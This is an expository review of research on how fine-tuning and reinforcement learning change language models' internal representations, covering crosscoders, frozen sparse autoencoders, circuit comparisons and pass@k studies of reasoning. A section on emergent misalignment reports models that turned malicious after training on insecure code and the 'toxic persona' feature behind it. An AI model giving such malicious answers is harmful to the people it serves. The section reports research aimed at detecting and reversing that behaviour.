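They compute β_chat in the same way and take the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat. Suppose cⱼ has length 1 and the latent has strength 4 on certain texts. If the chat model's activations extend 4 units along cⱼ on those texts and the base model's extend 3, then ν is 0.75, and the feature is mostly shared even if the decoder vectors suggest otherwise. A ratio near 0 means that the base model's activations lack the feature on those texts. Running the test separately on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed distinguishes the two artefacts. A shrunken feature appears in the missed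 part, and a decoupled one appears in the part that other latents rebuilt.

The remedy is a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of texts, about 100 per token on average. It does not penalize vector length, so it creates no pressure to shrink a short vector that still improves the fit. It also discourages splitting, because two active latents take up two places and a shared one takes up only one. The table gives the counts for both versions. The last column counts the latents that passed latent scaling, with a ratio below 0.2 for the missed part and below 0.5 for the rebuilt part.

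| Crosscoder | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only | Chat-only and passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 | 1,044 |
| BatchTopK | 5 | 62,373 | 134 | 133 |

With the L1 penalty, about two thirds of the apparently new features were false, compared with only one with BatchTopK. The table also shows some 900 fewer genuine features with BatchTopK, but that difference depends on the cut-off of 0.9. When Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK latents passed the test, however strict they made it. So 134 is not an estimate of how many features chat training added. Minder and colleagues found the same artefacts in two Llama 3 models, in a crosscoder that other researchers had trained, and in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning or on medical text.

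### The chat-specific features that survive

The remaining latents are easy to interpret. One activates when the user asserts something false. Its activation was 48 on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and zero on the claim that it is in Paris. Another responds to personal questions, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Others respond to jokes, to requests for a summary, to missing information or to the length of answer the user wants.

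Several concern refusal, and they divide the subject up surprisingly finely. The table shows the activations of four latents on four prompts.

| Latent | How to build a bomb? | Why are men so evil? | I really don't like French people | Should sex hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotypes | 0 | 54 | 48 | 0 |
| Harmful content in the message | 77 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
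| Sensitive subjects in general | 65 | 55 | 44 | 42 |

A fifth latent becomes active after the model has refused. Steering shows that at least two of these latents affect what the model writes. When Minder and colleagues added the latent for harmful instructions to the activations for "How do I make cheese?", the model declined and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength, it warned against generalising about groups of people. In both cases it went on to discuss cheese-making anyway.

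To measure how much of the chat model's behaviour the latents account for, the researchers ran the base model up to the middle layer, added the chat directions of chosen latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the token probabilities this produced and the chat model's own. Adding every latent in the dictionary reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over the first nine tokens they counted. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, the top half reduced the divergence over those first tokens by 50% and the bottom half by 6%, so Δ helps identify the latents that matter to the chat model's behaviour. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a high Δ reduced the divergence no more than the rest.

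About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at these markers and the base model's everywhere else worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. This resembles Laubrock's result on negated statements, where the change from the middle layers onward was at the positions after the statement. Much of chat training seems to affect the positions where the model prepares its answer.

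Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) are less confident in crosscoders in their later *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. The part of the activations that their crosscoder failed to rebuild closed as much of the gap over whole answers as the part it rebuilt, about 60% in each case. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the difference h_chat − h_base closed 88%, while its errors closed only 30%. The autoencoder also found many more chat-specific latents. Crosscoder training favours shared latents because one entry then serves two models. Minder and colleagues point out that BatchTopK will keep a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1 in the chat model. Crosscoders therefore find few chat-only latents partly because of how the method works.

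### New feature or new occasion

A latent can pass all of these tests even if the base model already had the representation. Suppose a base model has a direction for declining, which is active in stories where a character turns down a favour. After chat training, the same direction is also active when a user asks how to build a bomb. Only the chat model's activations contain the direction on these requests, so the crosscoder may well learn a chat-only latent for them. Latent scaling will confirm that the latent is chat-only, because the test only considers texts on which the latent is active. But fine-tuning would only have connected an existing representation to a new trigger.

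Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell new latents from old ones whose activation pattern has shifted. Such shifts appear to be common in their data. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs, each with one base-only and one chat-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, and in some they were almost never active together. In those cases, the two models represent something in nearly the same way but use it in different contexts.

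The false-information latent could be another case. Laubrock's base models already carried a nearly perfect signal for whether a statement was true, though in several of them the signal did not affect the answer. If Gemma's base model has a similar signal, chat training might only have had to combine it with the information that a user is making the claim to an assistant, without creating a new way to detect falsehood. Whether that combination counts as a new feature depends on the definition, as discussed at the start, and a crosscoder cannot settle it.

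According to Dumas and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder trained only on the chat model tends to use one latent for a direction wherever it is active, so a reused feature does not stand out, while a crosscoder gives the direction a separate latent for the new contexts in which it is active. A latent that appears chat-specific in the crosscoder but shared in the chat autoencoder would be a good candidate for reuse. A more direct check is to look for texts on which the chat direction is active in the base model, and to steer the base model with it. If steering makes the base model decline requests, the direction already had that role and fine-tuning reweighted it. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that base models do refuse some requests. Nobody seems to have run the steering check on all 134 latents.

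### What a frozen dictionary can and cannot show

A simpler approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on the original model, freeze it and apply it to the fine-tuned one. The advantage is that every feature in the autoencoder's dictionary was already present in the original model, because the dictionary never adapts to the fine-tuned one.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, which contrasted stable activations with unstable features, used this method on four copies of Gemma 3 1B. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Similarity for the sparse features was lowest, at 0.557, in layer 22 after 2,000 training examples on the sentence task. In layer 7 it was still 0.874.

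Two vectors with a high cosine can still differ substantially, which helps explain the gap between the two measures. At a cosine of 0.96, the lowest value for the raw activations, two vectors are about 16 degrees apart, and the part of one that is perpendicular to the other is 28% of its length. The autoencoder also sets each feature to zero unless it passes a threshold, so a small change in the activations can move many features across it. Part of the drop may also come from the autoencoder itself, which can describe a fine-tuned model less accurately than the model it was trained on.

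To find out which features had changed, the study extracted the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations. It then shifted the original activations one standard deviation along each direction and recorded which features switched on or off. A single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the movement in layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17% to 33% in layer 22. Some of the features that switched had no obvious connection to the training. For example, features for computer code made up 40% of those examined in layer 22 after the sentence task and 25% after mathematics.

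These percentages come from very few features, 4 out of 10 and 5 out of 20. The study examined only the ten features that switched most often for each unusual direction, so its totals depend on the number of directions, not on how many features switched. This undermines its most striking conclusion, that safety training is unlike other fine-tuning because it disrupts three times as many features in the early layer as in the late one. The totals are 30 and 10 because the early layer had three unusual directions and the late layer had one. The starting model had also been through instruction training, so an "old" feature here may not have come from pretraining.

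The more basic limit is that a frozen dictionary has no entry for a new feature. Suppose fine-tuning creates a direction n and activates it with strength 5, and n has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction of an old feature. Of those 5 units, 1.5 lie along the old direction, so the old feature may appear to have become stronger. The remaining vector, of length 4.8, is spread over other old features or left in the reconstruction error, which a list of features does not show. A study that uses only a frozen dictionary will therefore always find that fine-tuning changed the use of existing features. It can establish that an old feature became more or less active, but it cannot rule out other changes. The same limit applies to fixed-dictionary studies of reinforcement learning.

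The method can also fail to produce anything researchers can interpret, as happened when Dumas and colleagues looked for features of a frozen base-model autoencoder that were more active in Gemma 2's chat version. Their possible explanations include interference from the template markers, an autoencoder that was too small, and base and chat models that differed too much for this approach.

### Where in the network the changes fall

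In the sentence task, the late layer changed far more than the early one. Change concentrated near the output would fit the idea that fine-tuning leaves the representations in earlier layers alone and changes how the last layers use them. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested for this pattern in 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. Billa measured the change after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible, so a rotation of the whole space did not count as change. In 189 of 190 standard training runs, the change grew towards the output. The final layer accounted for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2 medium.

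Later layers usually receive larger updates, however, because they are closer to the loss. In a control experiment on five models, Billa rescaled the updates after every step so that all layers changed by the same proportion of their weights. In GPT-2, fine-tuned to predict the next token, the slope rose from 0.51 to 0.61. In Pythia-160m, trained the same way, it fell from 0.13 to zero. The difference partly follows the architecture. GPT-2 runs attention and the MLP one after the other within each layer, while Pythia runs them in parallel, but at 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters both designs kept a positive slope for next-token training. A concentration of change near the output can thus be a by-product of how training distributes updates, so by itself it is weak evidence that the model has kept its old representations and only learned to read them differently.

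### Comparing circuits

Researchers describe a circuit as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the connections through which one component affects another. Recruitment should then appear as new edges between existing nodes.

In 2024, Prakash and colleagues compared the circuits for entity tracking in the base model Llama 7B and in versions of it fine-tuned on conversation or arithmetic. Entity tracking means keeping track of what a text says about several things at once. For example, given a text that puts an apple in box F and a computer in box Q, the model has to complete "Box F contains the". The versions trained on arithmetic were much better at the task, although nothing in their training was about boxes.

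All the models used mainly the same circuit, which tracked the position of the correct item in the text in much the same way in each model. The researchers identified the circuit in the base model, then ran only the same components of a fine-tuned model. These components outperformed the entire base model. By copying activations from fine-tuned models into the base model, the researchers traced most of the improvement to better handling of positional information. Fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism, which is good evidence of reweighting in a real model. However, the base model could already do the task fairly well, so fine-tuning had a working mechanism to improve.

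Xu Wang and colleagues studied the opposite case in 2025, designing mathematical tasks on which the base model did badly and fine-tuning helped a great deal. They identified the circuit at several points during training and found that its nodes stayed largely the same while its edges changed substantially. Prakash and colleagues' account, in which fine-tuning sharpens a stable circuit, may therefore hold mainly for tasks the base model already does well. Where the base model performs poorly, fine-tuning seems to change the connections between components, which is closer to recruitment.

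The contrast between nodes and edges should be interpreted carefully, because nodes will look more stable than edges even by chance. A model with 400 components has nearly 80,000 possible connections between pairs of them. Two circuits of 1,000 randomly chosen connections each would share about 13 connections but almost all their components, because 1,000 connections are enough to reach nearly every component. High node similarity is informative only if it exceeds the overlap expected by chance.

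An attention head can also remain part of a circuit while fine-tuning changes its weights and thus what it computes, so a circuit with the same nodes may still contain a new feature. In the Mistral circuits mentioned earlier, the connections changed but the features might not have. To tell recruitment from creation, one would have to know what information passes along the edges before and after training, and neither circuit comparison was designed to determine this for every edge.

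Dumas and colleagues tried a cruder experiment, replacing the layers of Gemma's base model one by one with those of the chat model. The combined model began to follow instructions once they had replaced half the layers. When asked who had trained it, it named OpenAI and ChatGPT at early stages of the replacement. It correctly named Google only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. The researchers guess that the chat layers produced a representation of being a chatbot, and that the base model's remaining layers, trained on internet text, turned this into the best-known chatbot. If so, the later pretrained layers could already use a state that chat training had made active, and the chat model's later layers would have supplied only the right name.

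### Emergent misalignment as a test case

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. This is a useful test because the training data contained so little of the resulting behaviour. Several thousand examples of insecure code do not teach a model what a villain would say about the role of humans in society, so the model must have learned that in pretraining. How training on code brought it out is an open question.

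A team at OpenAI answered this later in 2025. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a base model's activations on pretraining text, then used the same autoencoder, unchanged, to look for features that had become more active in the misaligned models. Several of these features corresponded to what the team called misaligned personas. The most important, a "toxic persona" feature, is active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations improved the answers. The feature's activity also predicted which fine-tuned models would be misaligned. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

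These results support the view that fine-tuning increased the activation of a representation the model already had. The dictionary came from the base model, so the feature dates from pretraining, and the steering experiment shows that increasing its activation is enough to produce the behavior in a model that never trained on the bad code. By the definitions used here, this looks like reweighting. Before fine-tuning, the feature probably made the words of such characters more likely when a text was quoting one. After fine-tuning, it is active when the model answers as an assistant. This leaves open what made the feature more active. Training may have added a connection from assistant prompts to the persona, which would be recruitment at an earlier step. Because the dictionary was frozen, the analysis could not have shown a new feature that activates the persona.

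Later experiments with other tools support the same conclusion. Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted a direction for misalignment from one fine-tuned model and used it to remove the misbehaviour from others, including models trained on different kinds of bad advice. Different datasets would be unlikely to produce the same new direction independently, so this result suggests that the direction, or something close to it, was available before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic constructed directions for traits such as malice and flattery and found that they could use them to monitor and limit changes in a model's character during fine-tuning.

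Ordinary crosscoders do poorly on narrowly fine-tuned models because narrow training changes little. *Delta-Crosscoder* describes a version that prioritises directions that differ between the base and fine-tuned models. In models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, including some with emergent misalignment, it isolated latents that caused the trained behaviour and could be used to reduce it. This shows that the change is concentrated enough to find, but as with other crosscoders, a latent that shifts under narrow training may be new or may have existed before it.

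### Why narrow fine-tuning may mislead

Much of the evidence on emergent misalignment comes from models trained on a single kind of data, and such training leaves unusually clear traces. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had developed emergent misalignment from bad medical, sports or financial advice, six had learned a guessing game with a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

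The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then used a method called Patchscope to translate the average difference into related words. Although the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered the model fine-tuned to favour cats with its own average difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing about cosy coffee for cats.

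They then gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. With five prompts to test its guesses, the agent identified the general aim for 91% of the models. An agent that could only talk to the models managed 39%, even with 50 prompts.

One would expect overfitting to produce a constant offset that appears on every text. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by always making cake-related text slightly more likely. The researchers tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the offset with the base model's. This made predictions of the training documents worse in all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, as the overfitting explanation requires, but the result for the third was unclear. Mixing ordinary text into the training data also weakened the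 traces. Adding a tenth as much ordinary text as training data already made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general aim of the fine-tuning. However, some models, especially a small Llama, also learned the false facts less well.

Broad chat training left few or no traces of this kind. The researchers compared narrowly trained chat models with their base models, so the difference included all the chat training. The agent still identified the narrow training about as well as before. Training on documents about a single subject had left a stronger trace in the average activations than all the chat training had.

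Experiments on narrow fine-tuning can therefore exaggerate how simple the change is. One direction may explain the new behaviour of a model trained only on bad medical advice, but not that of an ordinary assistant, whose training covers thousands of subjects and has no common theme to overfit. This objection applies less to the persona findings than to most, because the same feature appeared after training on quite different subjects, and OpenAI's team also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning. The persona findings show that fine-tuning can work by making a pretrained representation of a character more active, but not that an ordinary assistant's character comes about in the same way.

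## Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning

If any kind of fine-tuning creates new representations, reinforcement learning on difficult problems is a likely candidate. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO train a model on existing answers, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts, so it could in principle find a method that is absent from its training data. Programs that play games such as Go have found new strategies this way. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also leads language models to new methods or only makes them more reliable at reasoning they could already do.

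Most of the experiments use verifiable rewards, where an automatic check gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model generates a group of answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

### The pass@k test

Suppose a trained model solves a problem on its first try and the base model gets it wrong. The base model may still be able to solve the problem, just not very often. To find out, researchers sample it k times and count the problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is

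pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.05, a single attempt nearly always fails, but the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and calculate how often a random selection of k would include a correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

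Pass@1 and pass@64 can rank two models differently when averaged over many problems. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt. It scores 5% at pass@1 and 96% at pass@64. Training then raises the chance to 90% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to 0.1% on the other 40. The trained model scores higher at pass@1, with 54%, but lower at pass@64, with about 62%.

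### The dispute in 2025

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were better at pass@1, but the original models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

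A model can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's answers to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Programming results showed the same pattern, and they are harder to reach by luck because the code has to pass a set of tests.

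Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already in the base models. As further evidence, they report that a base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one, provides a better argument. A distilled model stayed well above its base model at every k, so the test can detect an expansion in reasoning ability when there is one.

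Other work from 2025 suggests that reinforcement learning can add new reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained for much longer, using a method called ProRL. The resulting model could produce solutions absent from the base model, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026). In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models individual functions such as f and g but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them. The researchers report that this skill carried over to a different task in which the models had learned only the individual steps, whereas next-token training on the same data produced no such transfer.

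### How little it takes to bring reasoning out

Several studies from 2026 support the view that short training mostly makes existing reasoning more accessible. The simplest demonstration is in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, by Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026). They fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. When Olmo-3-7B had to begin with a full stop and blank line followed by "Okay", its score on a mathematics test rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%. Wang and colleagues chose openings after which a model's repeated answers agreed with each other, so they did not need to know the correct answers.

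Reinforcement learning seems to work the same way. It raised the probability of the effective opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. When Wang and colleagues gave the base and trained models identical text to continue, the models' next-token probabilities differed mainly at the first two positions of the answer. Longer answers do not fully explain the benefit, because some other openings led to about twice as many tokens but scored worse than no fixed opening.

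The word "Okay" has this effect because it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's midtraining data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and retrained the model. When answers started with "Chicken", this model scored 37.2%, while a model trained on the unedited version scored 2.4%. Training had evidently linked an arbitrary word to a way of working that the model already had or was acquiring at the same stage. The conclusion is limited because Olmo's base model had already trained on such examples, so the experiment mainly shows how little reinforcement learning needed to add. However, "Okay" already helped somewhat before midtraining.

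Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, applied the pass@k test to 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got wrong before training, when it always picked the most likely next token, and right afterwards. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. Its average success rate per attempt was 23.5%, and it solved 91% of the problems within 16 attempts. The base model could already solve these problems, but unreliably, so the results don't show what training does for problems it cannot solve.

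Du and colleagues also followed the features of a similar model through 600 steps of training. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the boundaries between steps, while some features for the content of problems weakened. Much of the measured improvement was in formatting. The reward required the answer to appear inside a particular wrapper, and the share of correct, properly wrapped answers rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of the wrapper rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the strengthened features' directions to the base model's activations produced about the same changes without training.

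A longer run of 2,000 steps produced a larger improvement, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when the wrapper is ignored. Du and colleagues describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would make the gain about 13 problems, so it could be partly due to chance.

One set of features matters for arithmetic. Removing it from the trained model cut accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features made almost no difference. The base model has these arithmetic features too, but their activity fades as the model generates text, whereas the trained model keeps them active. This looks like reweighting, but not a simple kind, because holding the features at a fixed level in the base model recovered only 6 points of a 34-point gain. The trained model must also control when and how they are active.

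Feature measurements like these could miss a new representation. Du and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on the later checkpoints as well as the base model, so it is less likely to miss new features than the frozen dictionaries discussed earlier. However, it left just over half of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the main measurements cover only the last token of the prompt, before the model has started to reason.

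### Choosing a method and getting better at it

A model may improve because it picks a better method for each problem or because it carries out a method more accurately. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) separates the two using a kind of arithmetic that a pretrained model is unlikely to have seen. The numbers 0 to 10 have arbitrary names that change from problem to problem, and results wrap around at 11. In an evaluation problem, the model starts from a known number and applies a series of steps. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 3. In an inversion problem, the model gets the result and must find the starting number.

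The researchers first fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions to problems of 2 to 5 steps. One group was trained only on forward solutions, which apply the steps in order, another only on backward solutions, which undo the steps from the end, and a third on a random mixture of the two. Forward solutions suit evaluation and backward ones suit inversion, though either can solve both. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, using either problems of the same length or longer ones. The table shows accuracy on problems of 6 to 9 steps.

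| Solutions taught | Problem type | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

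The models that knew both methods initially chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, they used forward solutions for evaluation and backward solutions for inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection, and it accounts for most of the improvement in these models. Strategy improvement is slower and is clearest in the models that knew only the backward method. Their accuracy on inversion rose from 38.9% to 96.0%, but only when they trained on problems longer than those they had already learned from.

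No model that had learned one method discovered the other, and the researchers saw no new patterns of reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning readily invents methods, but these models had few informative rewards to learn from. Guessing one of 11 names succeeds 9% of the time, so a model with 10.7% accuracy on long inversion problems got most of its rewards by luck, and reinforcing those answers would not teach it much. Guessing would also score 99.8% at pass@64, so pass@k needs either a check of the reasoning or answers that are hard to guess.

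### Combining steps into rules

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did find new reasoning. They trained a small transformer from scratch, so they knew exactly what its pretraining contained. The training data used an alphabet of 20 letters, with rules for expanding a letter into a string and contracting the string back. For example, if b can expand into dff, then dff can contract to b. In pretraining, the model learned from random chains of these steps. In reinforcement learning, it received a long string and had to contract it to the single letter the researchers had generated it from. The reward depended only on the final letter and the output format, so the model could write invalid steps in between.

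Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too short at the harder levels for a solution written one step at a time. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level and none of the 32 at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those two levels within 16 attempts.

It did so by combining steps. Suppose ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a. Contracting bae to a then takes two steps, bae → bc and bc → a. The trained model began to write bae → a directly, which the researchers call a macro contraction. It also learned to carry out two independent contractions at once. Neither kind of step appeared in the pretraining data. Macros started becoming more common after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500, and the model increasingly reused macros it had found earlier.

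The researchers compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successful answers and discards the rest. It improved faster at first but levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. GRPO also learns from failures. If n answers in a group of G succeed, and some pattern appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, GRPO changes the pattern's probability roughly in proportion to

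k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers succeed, and each pattern is scored by the fraction of successes that contain it minus the fraction of failures that do. A valid macro that appears in 3 successes and 3 failures scores 3/4 − 3/12 = 0.5, so it becomes more common. An invalid shortcut that appears in 2 successes and 9 failures scores 2/4 − 9/12 = −0.25, so it becomes rarer. Rejection fine-tuning would instead train the model to copy the shortcut, because it imitates everything in the successful answers.

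Each macro in this grammar is a fixed string, so the model could have memorised the useful ones. To test this, Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and logical circuits, using invented names for the logical operations. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the token limit but rarely solved larger ones, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts at each circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. It applied its two main macros correctly to every test circuit that needed them, although the variables had different names each time. It also simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X in 7 of 9 cases, a shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required.

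The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce steps that the starting model almost never writes. It is weaker evidence about which problems a model can solve, because much of the difference comes from the token limit. The pretrained model failed on the hardest strings partly because its step-by-step solutions did not fit within that limit, and it might have solved some of those strings with more space.

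### Looking for new concepts in tic-tac-toe

Most of these studies evaluate models mainly by their output, but Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, examined the internals of models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters as they learned tic-tac-toe through GRPO. The game has 5,478 legal positions, so the best move is always known. After training, the models chose it in 27% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and set-up. The original models chose it in at most 8% of cases, even when the researchers forced them to use the required answer format.

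Despite this improvement, probes read almost the same information from the activations before and after training. From the start, they could perfectly read whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the position was legal. They scored lower on concepts such as the strategic situation (for example, having to block the opponent) and the symmetry of the board, with scores between 0.68 and 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Training changed none of these scores by more than about 0.005.

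Before training, positions in a middle layer of the largest Qwen model separated mainly by whose turn it was. After training, they separated mainly by the stage of the game. Nagar and Tan conclude that training changed which features dominate but neither added nor removed concept information. The evidence for this change comes from a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, so the probe scores deserve more weight.

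The reordering may not have caused the models' improvement in play. Nagar and Tan paired game positions that had different best moves and copied the activations at the answer position from one to the other. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model's choice to the other game position's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without copying. Copying had no effect in the middle layers. One explanation is that training taught the later layers to use information the model already contained, much as in Laubrock's experiment with negated statements. Another is that the model works out the strategy in the reasoning it writes before answering. The probes would not detect this because they were applied only to the last token of the prompt, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge.

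Evidence from other reasoning models also favours reuse. Hu and colleagues describe work in which base models already had directions for backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Other researchers found that many new attention heads became involved in reasoning during supervised fine-tuning and distillation, but far fewer during GRPO. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation extends what a model can solve and reinforcement learning does not, at least in the runs they tested.

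### Why the results differ

The length of training explains part of the disagreement. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps and mostly involved formatting, while reasoning improved later and more slowly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues stopped training after 500 to 1,000 steps. Macros took thousands of iterations to spread in the letter-rewriting model, though steps in different set-ups are not directly comparable. Longer training does not guarantee new abilities, since Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 decline as training continued.

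Model size is a less convincing explanation. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept their lead over their base models as k increased, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank. But the test stopped at k = 16, and Yue and colleagues found that base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up. They also found much the same results from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

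What the model learned before reinforcement learning seems to matter most. When Abdulsalam and colleagues broke up chains of contractions in the pretraining data but kept the total number of contractions the same, the model developed hardly any macros. It needed practice at sustained reduction as well as knowledge of the rules. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found something similar with chains of arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems when the supervised examples included chains of two. It brought no improvement when the examples included no chains, even though the models could solve the individual problems.

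That last result conflicts with the claim of Yuan and colleagues that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills learned separately. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile them. Qu taught copies of three small models one or both of two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit. Qu also trained some copies on 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations. All the copies then received the same reinforcement learning on sequences of two to four operations. The table shows pass@64 on new sequences before and after reinforcement learning.

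| Learned before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, and 100 combinations | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| Both, and 300 combinations | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

The two Qwen models knew both operations perfectly, but this was not enough because they never produced a complete solution that training could reward. Gemma did just as badly on the test sequences, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes probably got its training started. A hundred examples of combinations gave all three models enough successes to learn from.

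On this account, Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that already produced complete solutions fairly often, so training could do little more than amplify them. Yuan and colleagues tested models that had learned the individual steps but not their combinations. Training can discover a combination only if the model sometimes produces one by chance. Qu's models are small and the task is artificial, but the same idea explains why Krishnamurthy and colleagues needed two-part examples.

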